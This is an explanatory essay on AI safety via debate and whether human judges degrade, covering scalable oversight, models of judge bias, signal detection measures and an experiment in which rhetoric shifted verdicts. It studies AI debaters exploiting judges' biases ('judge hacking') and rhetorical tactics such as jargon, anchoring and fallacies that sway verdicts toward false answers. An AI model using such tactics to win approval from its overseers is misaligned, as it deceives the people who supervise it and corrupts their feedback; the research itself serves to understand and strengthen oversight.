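# Judge degradation in AI debate: can human judges keep assessing arguments independently of their persuasive force?

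## How AI debate works and what it asks of the human judge

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge decides which answer is right. Training rewards the debater that wins the verdict, so both gradually learn to argue in whatever way wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the procedure in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

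Training pushes debaters toward arguments with persuasive force, meaning the power to move the judge for whatever reason. Debate therefore yields true answers only if the judge responds mostly to argument quality, meaning how well the reasons support the conclusion. Judge degradation would be a lasting loss of the ability to tell argument quality from persuasive force, caused by exposure to adversarial arguments.

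### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Developers already use human judgments to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model trains to score well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the people giving the scores cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training produces models that sound truthful whether or not they are.

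Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for both the wider problem and the methods meant to solve it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, define the problem as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days, and produces something like a research paper. A supervisor with only an afternoon cannot repeat that work. Software cannot always check it either. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, so a person has to be involved at some point.

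Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by asking what a person can still do as tasks get harder. A person can demonstrate some tasks for the system to imitate. Other tasks, such as a backflip in a robot's body, are ones a person cannot demonstrate but can recognise when done well. On still harder tasks, an answer's flaws may be too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but that criticism might itself be wrong, and then someone has to show why. In debate, the two systems keep criticising each other until the remaining disagreement is small enough for a person to settle.

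### The procedure, and a holiday in Bali

In the 2018 proposal, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Then the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. One possible instruction to the judge is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses.

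The original rules let both debaters choose their answers, even the same one. Experimenters usually assign one true answer and one false one instead, because they want to know whether the truth wins when a debater argues against it. The debates are for training the system, and once training is over, users can skip the debate and take the debater's opening answer. A wrong verdict during training does more harm than a single wrong answer because the reward trains the debater to argue that way again.

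*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates the game with an assistant that helps someone decide where to go on holiday. One debater, Red, proposes Alaska, and the other, Blue, proposes Bali. The judge has some feeling for which sounds nicer but knows little about either. Red then objects that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Red is winning until Blue replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Red has nothing to add, so Bali wins.

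One sentence reversed the judge's verdict and another restored it. The judge knew neither fact beforehand and only had to see why each mattered once a debater mentioned it. But a judge who felt sure after the passport objection and stopped there would have rewarded the wrong debater. In the 2018 version of the example, the debate ends when one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind, however confident the judge already is.

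Red could instead have argued that Bali is too hot. Blue would have replied that this traveller prefers too hot to too cold, Red that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Blue that it is January, so Red would still have lost. The full case for Bali is a tree of every such point and counterpoint, far too large for anyone to read, and a debate follows only one branch. If Red is a strong debater and chose the passport argument as the best available attack, its failure is evidence that the other attacks would have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a professional's opening move but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals.

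### Why honesty is supposed to win

Debate depends on Irving and Askell's hypothesis that optimal play, meaning the argument most convincing to a human, results in true and useful answers. The underlying claim in the 2018 paper is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

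One reason to believe this is that a lie has to fit the facts around it. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge cannot see the photograph, and each debater may reveal a single pixel of it. Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice, who is honest, marks a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot concede that it is an eye, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that a blade of grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob commits himself to another claim with every answer, until the two disagree about one pixel and Alice reveals it.

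In informal play the honest debater usually won, but Irving and Askell were wary of concluding much from this. A judge could ruin the game by asking both players to list as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is hard for a human liar but might not be for an AI system.

The other reason is mathematical. Suppose a simple algorithm, *H*, replaces the human judge and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. Alone, *H* can answer only fairly easy questions (the class P). If an AI system can give *H* a piece of evidence *x* to check, *H* can also handle any question *q* for which a "yes" answer means that some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true (the class NP). If an opponent can then reply with *y*, the first system wins only if there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is true. Each further round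 adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can do this. Alice states how many primes there are up to some large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, Bob again picks a half, and they repeat this until one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of about a trillion numbers takes about forty halvings. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number to catch a false total. If Alice's counts are true, Bob has no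 winning reply.

This result describes an idealised game in which, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge, judges are limited but make no errors and debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters may be unable to find the flaw in a false argument, and real judges make mistakes even when the decisive point is in front of them. Judges may also check a claim correctly and still be misled because, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues, the framing of truthful evidence affects how people interpret it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models human error in a related exchange between one person and one AI system. Its guarantees depend partly on how often the person carries out a check incorrectly, so they weaken if that error rate rises.

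The 2018 paper's only formal experiment used no people. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The lies that still worked were concentrated where this judge was weak, around the digits 8 and 9. It was easy to convince that a 5 was an 8, or that a 4 was a 9. With random pixels, its errors had been more scattered.

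### Debate as an amplifier

Human judges have their own weaknesses, including belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Soon after the debate proposal appeared, Leike and colleagues (2018) asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* whether people could judge accurately when the debaters were better than the judges at persuasion and deception.

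Irving and Askell conjectured that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. Some judges drop their biases once someone points them out, or can check facts but do not know where to look. An honest debater can supply the correction or the facts to check, and these judges will then reach better verdicts than they could have alone. A judge with strong confirmation bias might instead accept misleading evidence and refuse to hear why it misleads. The best strategy against such a judge is to exploit the bias, and debaters would learn to do so in training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls this kind of failure judge hacking.

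If the conjecture is right, debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and makes matters worse for judges below it. Irving and Askell called this only an intuition and did not know which side of the threshold people are on. The zone between success and failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. The conjecture implies that a modest decline in judging ability could matter a great deal for a judge who started just above the threshold, because training that had rewarded honesty would start to reward exploitation.

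### Who does the judging

In this literature, "judge" means three different things, only one of which is a person reading debates. Michael and colleagues used only human judges. Their 19 participants, most of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges on questions about short stories that the judge had not read.

Other researchers use AI models in place of human judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had weaker language models judge stronger ones, to imitate the gap between people and the systems they may one day supervise. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on verdicts from the smaller Flash Lite, which was not itself trained during the experiment. Keeping the judge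 fixed makes the debaters' learning easy to isolate, but it also means that no experiment of this design can detect a judge changing.

AI judges used in place of humans do not reproduce human verdicts very closely either. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that AI judges agreed with human judges on 67.9% of debates when the AI judges had no personas and 66.1% when they were given human personas.

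A third possibility is a model trained on people's verdicts. Irving and colleagues expected that having people judge every debate would be too expensive, so they proposed training a reward predictor on a sample of human verdicts and using it to judge most of the other debates. They assumed that judging is easier than debating, in which case the predictor can be less capable than the debaters. Developers can test it by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate. Buhl and colleagues allow for such judges in their safety argument, which assumes that "(simulated) human inputs" reward correct answers reliably enough. A predictor is not subject to fatigue, but it learns the habits of the people whose verdicts it is trained on. If their judgment declined, a predictor trained on early verdicts would be unaffected, but one retrained on later verdicts would reproduce the decline.

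### Consultancy, the comparison case

To find out whether the opposing debater helps the judge, researchers need a version of the procedure without that debater. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose. The judge talks to a single consultant, who argues for one of two answers. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The judge can ask questions and decides when to stop. The consultant may write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge receives the same amount of material in both procedures.

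They describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one person relies on a single untrustworthy expert who deliberately argues for a falsehood in half the cases. Their judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. This gap could arise because a debate gives the judge both sides of the case, because it lets each side attack the other, or both. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated these effects with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a consultant's case for each answer side by side and neither consultant replies to the other. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy comes from refutation.

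### A judge who has to last

Irving and Askell write that "once the judge is fixed", what matters is whether debaters learn to help the judge or to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Researchers can fix a neural network by freezing it, but a human judge may have to keep reading a great many debates. Irving and Askell could not rule out needing thousands or even tens of thousands of people to complete between one million and several tens of millions of brief tasks such as judging a debate, or around a thousand per person. Buhl and colleagues would continue training while the system is in use, so their plan needs reliable verdicts long after the first round of training.

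In early work on AI debate, Irving and colleagues thought judges might improve with practice. Irving and Askell cited the "superforecasters", amateurs with an unusual talent for predicting world events, who stayed accurate for years and got better with careful practice. But forecasters eventually find out whether they were right. Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after each debate, and noted that a working AI debate system might not be able to do this. A judge in such a system could read a thousand skilful arguments for false conclusions without ever learning which conclusions were false. The honesty hypothesis depends on that judge still being good enough for honesty to be the winning strategy. Can people keep assessing arguments on their merits for that long, or does judging itself wear down the ability?

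## What independent judgment is and what its degradation would be

To test whether judging wears down a person's ability to assess arguments, researchers have to define that ability and say what losing it would look like. Counting wrong verdicts is not enough, because a judge may make more mistakes when the questions get harder, when the debaters get more persuasive, or when it is late in the day. Judge degradation is a change in the judge, so its definition has to exclude other causes of error.

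### Quality, force and truth

Argument quality depends on the reasons an argument gives, while persuasive force is the effect the argument has on the judge. Both are distinct from whether the conclusion is true, since good arguments sometimes lead to wrong answers and bad arguments to right ones.

All three often go together, and researchers sometimes measure one under the name of another. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, an experiment on how people resist persuasion, measured "perceived argument quality" with a 1-to-9 rating of how persuasive the arguments were.

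*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) ranked the same debaters once by a rough measure of argument quality and once by persuasive force, and the rankings differed. Thirteen computer science students and nine AI systems argued about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. For the first ranking, software built on a formal theory of dialogue tracked each side's claims, and a debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. For the second, more than 3,000 people read pairs of short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. They ranked all nine AI systems above all thirteen students. Under the formal rules, students took five of the top ten places, including first, but the student who came first ranked only fifteenth with the readers. The formal ranking is a rough measure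 of quality because each AI system decided for itself whether it had conceded, so a system could avoid losing by refusing to concede.

An argument can also be persuasive without moving people towards the truth. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026), AI-written reasons for an answer raised people's average rating of its plausibility and AI-written reasons against it lowered that rating, though only one of these shifts could be towards the truth for any given answer.

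The holiday debate between Red and Blue shows that an argument's quality does not determine whether its conclusion is true. Red's passport objection was a good reason to reject Bali, given what the judge knew at that point, but Bali was still the right answer. Blue would have made a bad argument for the right answer by claiming that Bali was the best choice because nowhere else was better.

An argument can be persuasive without sounding rhetorical. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 AI judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. When a plain explanation accompanied a wrong answer, the judges' rejection rate fell by 12.7 percentage points on average. Explanations written using persuasion techniques, of which the study tested 41, lowered it by 12.5 points. Some techniques made the text much more rhetorical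 than others did, but they worked no better. Style is therefore a poor guide to persuasive force, and researchers have to measure that force by its effect on verdicts.

A judgment is independent when it depends on the quality of the arguments and changes little in response to features irrelevant to that quality. This definition is hard to apply in some cases.

### Hard cases

A judge can show independent judgment and still be wrong. Philosophers call an argument sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them with certainty, so a sound argument cannot have a false conclusion. But as *On the prospect of an experimental account of argumentation* points out, other arguments support their conclusions only to some degree, and most arguments in a debate are of this kind. Suppose a suspect's fingerprints are on the safe, the suspect needed money and nobody can confirm an alibi.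 The case is strong, but the suspect may still be innocent. If so, a judge who finds the suspect guilty on that evidence has followed the reasons and reached the wrong answer.

One wrong verdict is therefore weak evidence about a judge's independence. Researchers need many debates, in which the true side usually has the better reasons, so that a judge who follows the quality of the arguments will be right more often than one who does not. Debate also offers some protection against such errors, because the other debater has a strong incentive to mention that the suspect used to work at the bank and touched the safe every day.

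A confident tone is a harder case. A doctor may sound sure of a diagnosis because they have seen the illness many times. Their tone adds nothing to the reasons they give, but a patient can reasonably take it as a sign of expertise. Emotion can be relevant in a similar way. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, object to treating every emotional appeal as a fallacy, since people in a burning house are right to be afraid.

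Whether such a feature is irrelevant depends on the debates being judged. If confident debaters are right more often than hesitant ones, confidence is useful evidence. Training in AI debate tends to destroy that connection, because a debater earns the same reward for sounding sure whether the answer they defend is true or false. The habit of trusting confidence, which served the judge well with doctors, can then mislead them. If the judge notices this and stops relying on tone, their verdicts will change because their judgment has improved.

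Changing sides does not show a lack of independence either. The holiday judge changed sides twice, each time in response to a relevant fact. A judge who had settled on Alaska at the start and ignored everything afterwards would have been harder to persuade but would have reached the wrong verdict. So to measure independence, researchers have to find out what changes a judge's mind rather than how rarely it changes.

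### A judge with two weights

A simple model makes the definition more exact. Suppose one side in each debate is honest, meaning that it argues for the right answer. Let q be that side's advantage in argument quality. Let p be its advantage in persuasive features that do not bear on the answer, such as fluency or length. Either number is negative when the other side has the advantage. The judge gives weight w_q to quality and weight w_p to the irrelevant features. Then:

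P(honest side wins) = σ(w_q·q + w_p·p), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Zero maps to 50%, large positive numbers map to nearly 100%, and large negative numbers map to nearly 0%. A perfectly independent judge would have a large w_q and a w_p of zero.

In a debate where the honest side has better reasons but its opponent is more fluent, q = 1 and p = −1. The judge starts with weights w_q = 2 and w_p = 0.5, so the weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the honest side wins 82% of the time.

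Suppose that after a year of judging, w_q has fallen to 1.5 and w_p has risen to 1.0. The sum is then 0.5, and the honest side wins only 62% of the time. This shift in weight from quality to fluency is what degradation would look like in this model.

But the win rate can fall by the same amount without any change in the judge. If the original judge meets an opponent whose training has increased its persuasive advantage, so that p = −3, the sum is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the honest side again wins 62% of the time. It also wins 62% of the time if the opponent finds better reasons for the false answer and q drops to 0.5. The fall in the win rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the judge, the opponent's persuasive advantage or the quality of its reasons changed.

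Researchers can separate a change in the judge from the other changes by using an anchor debate, which has a known answer and fixed difficulty and is given to judges at different times. Because q and p stay the same, a lower chance of a correct verdict means that something about the judge has changed. In this example, the anchor is the original debate, with q = 1 and p = −1.

| What has happened | w_q | w_p | q | p | Honest side wins new debates | Honest side wins the anchor debate |
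|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 82% | 82% |
| The judge's weights drift | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1 | −1 | 62% | 62% |
| The opponent becomes more persuasive | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −3 | 62% | 82% |
| The opponent finds better reasons | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 62% | 82% |
| The weights drift and the opponent becomes more persuasive | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1 | −3 | 18% | 62% |

Whether researchers can detect the drift depends on which anchor debates they choose. Suppose they picked a debate in which the honest side had both the better reasons and the better style, with q = 1 and p = 1. The original judge would get it right 92% of the time (2 + 0.5 = 2.5), but so would the judge whose weights had drifted (1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5), so researchers would not see the drift. Some anchor debates therefore need to give the false side the more persuasive presentation. Researchers also need several anchors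 with different mixtures of quality and style, because they cannot estimate two weights from a single win rate.

In the last row of the table, either change alone would lower the honest side's chance of winning by about 20 percentage points, but together they lower it by 64. The judge is now wrong more often than right, and always errs towards the more persuasive side. Averaging many verdicts does not remove a systematic error like this. If eleven judges voted independently, the majority would be right about 80% of the time if each judge had a 62% chance of being right, but less than 1% of the time if each had an 18% chance. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight.

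The numbers in this example are only an illustration, and neither q nor p has a natural unit, but researchers do use equations of this form. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used a logistic equation to estimate how far rhetoric moved human verdicts when the underlying evidence stayed the same. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, fitted a larger version to 21 AI judges, each of which compared pairs of responses on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. The weights differed considerably between judges, but each judge's weights came out much the same when Cao and colleagues estimated them from different halves of the data. Studying drift requires this stability, because a gradual change can't be detected in weights that vary widely from sample to sample. Nobody has yet shown that the weights are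 this stable for people judging AI debates.

Cao and colleagues add that such weights describe a judge's behaviour and not its internal workings. The same caution applies to human judges. A fall in w_q could mean that the judge no longer notices which reasons are better, or that the judge notices but cares less. These two problems would probably need different remedies.

Real persuasion is also more complicated than a sum of two terms. Chen and colleagues used language models to make fallacious arguments more emotional while keeping their reasoning the same. People became worse at identifying the fallacies but found the arguments only slightly more convincing. The emotional style seems to have made the bad reasoning harder to see, so p was interfering with the judge's view of q, an effect the model does not include.

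### Four things that are not degradation

Judge degradation is a lasting loss of independent judgment caused by adversarial arguments. Each part of this definition rules out something else that could produce similar verdicts.

Susceptibility is a judge's existing tendency to respond to irrelevant features. The judge in the example is susceptible from the start, because w_p = 0.5. If w_p were zero, the honest side would win 88% of the time instead of 82%. An experiment in which each person judges one debate can measure susceptibility, but it cannot show whether that person used to be less susceptible.

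Fatigue lowers a judge's performance temporarily. Suppose it halves both weights, to w_q = 1 and w_p = 0.25. The honest side would then win the anchor debate 68% of the time instead of 82%. The judge would still give quality four times as much weight as style, but their verdicts would be noisier. If the rate returns to 82% after a night's sleep, the judge was tired. Fatigue might affect the two weights differently, so researchers can't identify it from the pattern of errors alone. They have to test the judge again after a rest.

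Judge hacking is a change in the debaters. In the third row of the table, for example, the opponent has learned to make p more negative and the judge has not changed. Kenton and colleagues used a frozen AI judge, so when its verdicts became less closely related to the correct answers, the cause had to be the model in training. With human judges, hacking and degradation could happen together, and more persuasive opponents might even cause the degradation.

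The remaining case is a change in the judge's general trust or suspicion. A judge who has read hundreds of misleading arguments might start to doubt everything an AI system says. In a debate between two AI systems, this doubt may apply equally to both sides and leave the verdict unchanged. It matters more when the judge has to accept or reject a single claim, as in consultancy. There, a more suspicious judge will reject more false claims but also more true ones, so it is unclear whether their judgment has got worse.

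Signal detection theory, a set of methods for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates the two possibilities. Researchers need two numbers: the share of true claims that the judge accepts, H, and the share of false claims that the judge accepts, F. They then calculate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is discrimination, or how well the judge separates true claims from false ones. At d′ = 0, the judge accepts both equally often. The second measure, c, is response bias. A positive c means the judge leans towards rejecting claims, and a negative c towards accepting them.

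Suppose a judge accepts 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones, which gives a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A year later they have grown suspicious and accept only 69% of true claims and 7% of false ones. Their c has risen to about 0.5 because they demand more before accepting a claim, but their d′ is still about 2, so they separate true claims from false ones as well as before. If they had instead ended up accepting 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones, c would still be 0, but d′ would have fallen to about 1 because they had become worse at telling true claims from false ones.

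Accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the suspicious judge's accuracy falls from 84% to 81%, although their discrimination is unchanged. Accuracy can also hide a large change. When Cai and colleagues added plausible explanations to the proposed answers, average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. The judges had become much more willing to accept wrong answers, but they had also become more willing to accept right ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The average c shifted towards acceptance by about 0.4, with no clear change in average d′. These were AI judges' immediate responses to the text they were shown, so the result is not evidence of lasting changes in people, but it shows why accuracy alone would be a bad way to look for them.

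A shift in c can still do harm, because a judge who accepts nearly everything will reward many false claims, however good their discrimination. But it is easier to correct than a loss of discrimination, for example by asking the judge for confidence ratings and changing the rating that counts as acceptance. If the judge can no longer distinguish true claims from false ones, changing that threshold only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other.

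The essay *Can We Trust the Judge?* proposes applying signal detection to human judges of AI debates. Besides choosing a winner, judges would rate the truth of each smaller claim within a debate and say how confident they were. Researchers could then calculate d′ from many decisions per debate instead of one, and check whether judges were more confident when they were right. The proposal is for studying human error in general, but repeating the measurements on anchor debates would let researchers study degradation.

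Even a lasting fall in d′ would not show what caused it. Judges might get worse because they were bored with the work or had stopped caring about the pay. To attribute the fall to adversarial arguments, researchers would need to compare these judges with similar people who had done as much reading and judging without anyone trying to mislead them.

### Can people rate quality at all?

All of this assumes that people have some independent judgment to lose. A sceptic could argue that people never assess an argument's quality separately from its style or their own beliefs. In that case, w_q would just be a name for whatever part of their judgments persuasion doesn't explain.

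A good deal of evidence supports the sceptic. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments on how Americans rate everyday political arguments, published in *Cognition* by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London. Participants reported how far they believed eight political claims, such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S.", and rated the quality of an argument about each topic. The good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while the bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. A separate group had already rated the good arguments as better when shown the two side by side.

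Participants rated the good arguments higher, but their agreement with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. One possible explanation was that asking participants about their beliefs first had led them to think those beliefs were supposed to matter. In the second experiment, half of the participants rated the arguments before reporting their beliefs, and this made no apparent difference.

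The third experiment is the hardest for defenders of human judges to explain. Some of its arguments contained evidence both for and against their conclusion. The researchers made left-leaning and right-leaning versions from essentially the same sentences by reordering them and changing the conclusion. Participants on each side preferred the version that matched their politics. Both versions had the same flaw, and it was visible in the text. This makes the preference hard to justify as suspicion of a hidden flaw, which can be reasonable when an argument's conclusion contradicts everything one knows.

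Wolfe and Kurby (2016) reported a similar effect in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) found that 840 British adults rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their existing attitudes. Replacing people with AI judges does not solve the problem. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges also confuse agreement with quality, even when instructed to judge rhetoric alone.

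Style causes a different difficulty. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 152 opening speeches by expert human debaters with 152 that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote on the same topics. The judges were five AI models, chosen because their ratings of older speeches had matched human ratings well. All five gave the GPT-4.1 speeches higher scores on average, but no people rated those speeches.

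This result does not establish that GPT-4.1 had better arguments, because each judge gave a single score, from 1 to 5, for whether the text was a good opening speech. That score mixes the strength of the arguments with relevance, factual accuracy and style. The GPT-4.1 speeches had tidy paragraphs, an introduction, three arguments and a summary, while the human speeches were transcripts of people talking. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' preference for a certain style may partly explain the result. Asking human judges for the same score would not have solved this, because nobody could have told how much of it reflected quality.

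The sceptic is right that researchers cannot simply treat people's ratings of an argument's quality as a measure of it, but researchers can assess quality independently of those ratings. Deans-Browne and Singmann could compare the effects of belief and quality only because they had decided in advance which arguments were good. Their participants gave quality some weight, but little compared with belief. In a separate paper, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann note a similar mixture in tests of formal logic, where people typically can distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones, though imperfectly, and also favour arguments with believable conclusions.

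Experiments on debate can measure independence in two ways without asking anyone to rate it. Researchers can use questions with known answers and count how often judges reach the correct verdict when the honest side is the less persuasive one. They can also show different judges two versions of a debate with the same facts and reasons but different presentation. If the verdicts differ by more than chance, the presentation is responsible. If researchers also improve each side's presentation in turn, as Liu and colleagues did, they can separate a preference for the improved style from a preference for the truth.

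Experiments can also keep prior beliefs from influencing judges. Michael and colleagues asked judges about short stories they had not read, so the judges had no long-held opinions to defend. This makes independent judgment easier to measure, but it may make human judges look better than they would on a question about immigration or abortion.

There is also some evidence that people agree more about the particular strengths of a text than about which text is best. Cao and colleagues asked seven people to compare pairs of responses on which AI judges had disagreed. Two people comparing the same pair chose the same winner only 57.6% of the time, but they agreed 92.8% of the time about which response had more of a particular attribute. If this holds for arguments, much of the disagreement between judges comes from how they weigh the attributes they see. But the study used just 21 pairs, and some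 attributes are harder to agree on than others. When the AI judges in the same study chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time about which response was more factually accurate, which is one of the most important attributes in a debate.

Researchers can write anchor debates with known answers about detective stories or solved mathematics problems, but developers want to use debate for questions that nobody can yet answer. A judge might stay independent on the first kind of question but not on the second, where they have less knowledge to rely on. Steady results on anchor debates would therefore be reassuring only to the extent that the anchors resembled the debates the judge was there to settle.

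## How far rhetoric moves a verdict within a single debate

Liu and colleagues measured how far rhetoric moves people who judge a single debate. They used debates about four detective stories, which have known answers because the author eventually names the culprit. The judges' susceptibility to rhetoric in this experiment is the baseline against which researchers would have to measure any decline.

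In one of the stories, a wealthy hostess leaves a diamond necklace on her bed during a cocktail party and it disappears. One AI debater correctly accused Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. The other accused Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. Both guests had gone to the restroom, from which the necklace was visible.

The other debates followed the same plan. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the website 5-Minute Mystery had found most suspicious. Each side recounted the facts that favoured it, made its accusation, then replied to the other side. The debaters could interpret the facts differently but could not invent any. Participants read only the debate, not the story.

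### Manipulating both sides

Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite one side of a debate in one of four ways. In the anchoring version, the debater kept returning to a fact from its opening and asked whether anything later outweighed it. The jargon version described ordinary facts in legal or technical terms, so that a witness's mistake about the time might become "a localized temporal inconsistency". The fallacy version relied on a common error of reasoning, such as treating one outburst at a coworker as proof of a violent character. The longer version added a second reason for the accusation, with more facts and explanation.

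The researchers applied each manipulation to the true accusation in some debates and to the false one in others, so that they could tell whether it attracted judges or confused them. If jargon attracts judges, accuracy falls when the false side uses it and rises when the true side does. If jargon makes the whole debate harder to follow, more judges guess, and accuracy falls whichever side uses it. Adding jargon only to false accusations would not have separated these explanations, because both predict lower accuracy in that case.

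A rise of that kind would not show better judgment. Someone who picks the right suspect because the accusation sounded technical is as susceptible to rhetoric as someone who picks the wrong one for the same reason. So Liu and colleagues counted how often people chose the manipulated side, whether or not it was right.

Each story had one unaltered debate and 16 manipulated ones, for a total of 68 debates across all the stories. The researchers recruited 400 people online and excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. The remaining 369 each judged one debate after a short practice round and earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they identified the culprit.

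### A shift of 8.6 points

The first speaker won 66.9% of participants' votes when the manipulation was on that speaker's side and 49.7% when it was on the second speaker's side. The average shift towards the manipulated side was half that difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval | Judges who identified the manipulated side |
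|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 | 30% |

No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect. Only about 75 people judged debates of each type, too few to reliably detect a shift of this size, and the differences between the four estimates could easily be due to chance. The results support the claim that these kinds of rhetoric move verdicts, but they aren't precise enough to rank the kinds by effect.

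The four also differ in how clearly they count as rhetoric. The long version contained an additional reason, which a judge who follows argument quality might properly give some weight. But fallacies make an argument worse, so such a judge should move away from the side that uses them. The estimated shift was toward that side, and a larger experiment on fallacies alone would be a particularly good test of human judges.

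Participants were about as accurate in the manipulated debates as in the unaltered ones. The published percentages imply that 37 of 72 participants (51.4%) identified the culprit in the unaltered debates, and 153 of 297 (51.5%) did so in the manipulated ones. The rhetoric changed which debates people got right, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

Both figures are barely better than a coin toss, even though one side in every debate was telling the truth. This is partly because the way Liu and colleagues built the debates made them close. They chose a plausible rival for each culprit, had a language model pick out the strongest evidence against each suspect, and rejected any debate in which an AI judge scored either side below 27 out of 30 for quality. Judges are easiest to sway when they are undecided. In the logistic equation that Liu and colleagues fitted, the manipulation had a strength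 of 0.366. If the false side used it in an evenly balanced debate, the true side's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 41%. In a debate that the true side would otherwise win 90% of the time, its chance would fall only to 86%.

Surprisingly, 70.8% of participants chose the first speaker in the unaltered debates, more than the 66.9% who did so when a manipulation favored that speaker. But only 72 people judged unaltered debates, so the true figure could be about ten points higher or lower. The comparison between the two manipulated groups is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how far either manipulation shifted verdicts from the unaltered baseline.

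### What the shift leaves out

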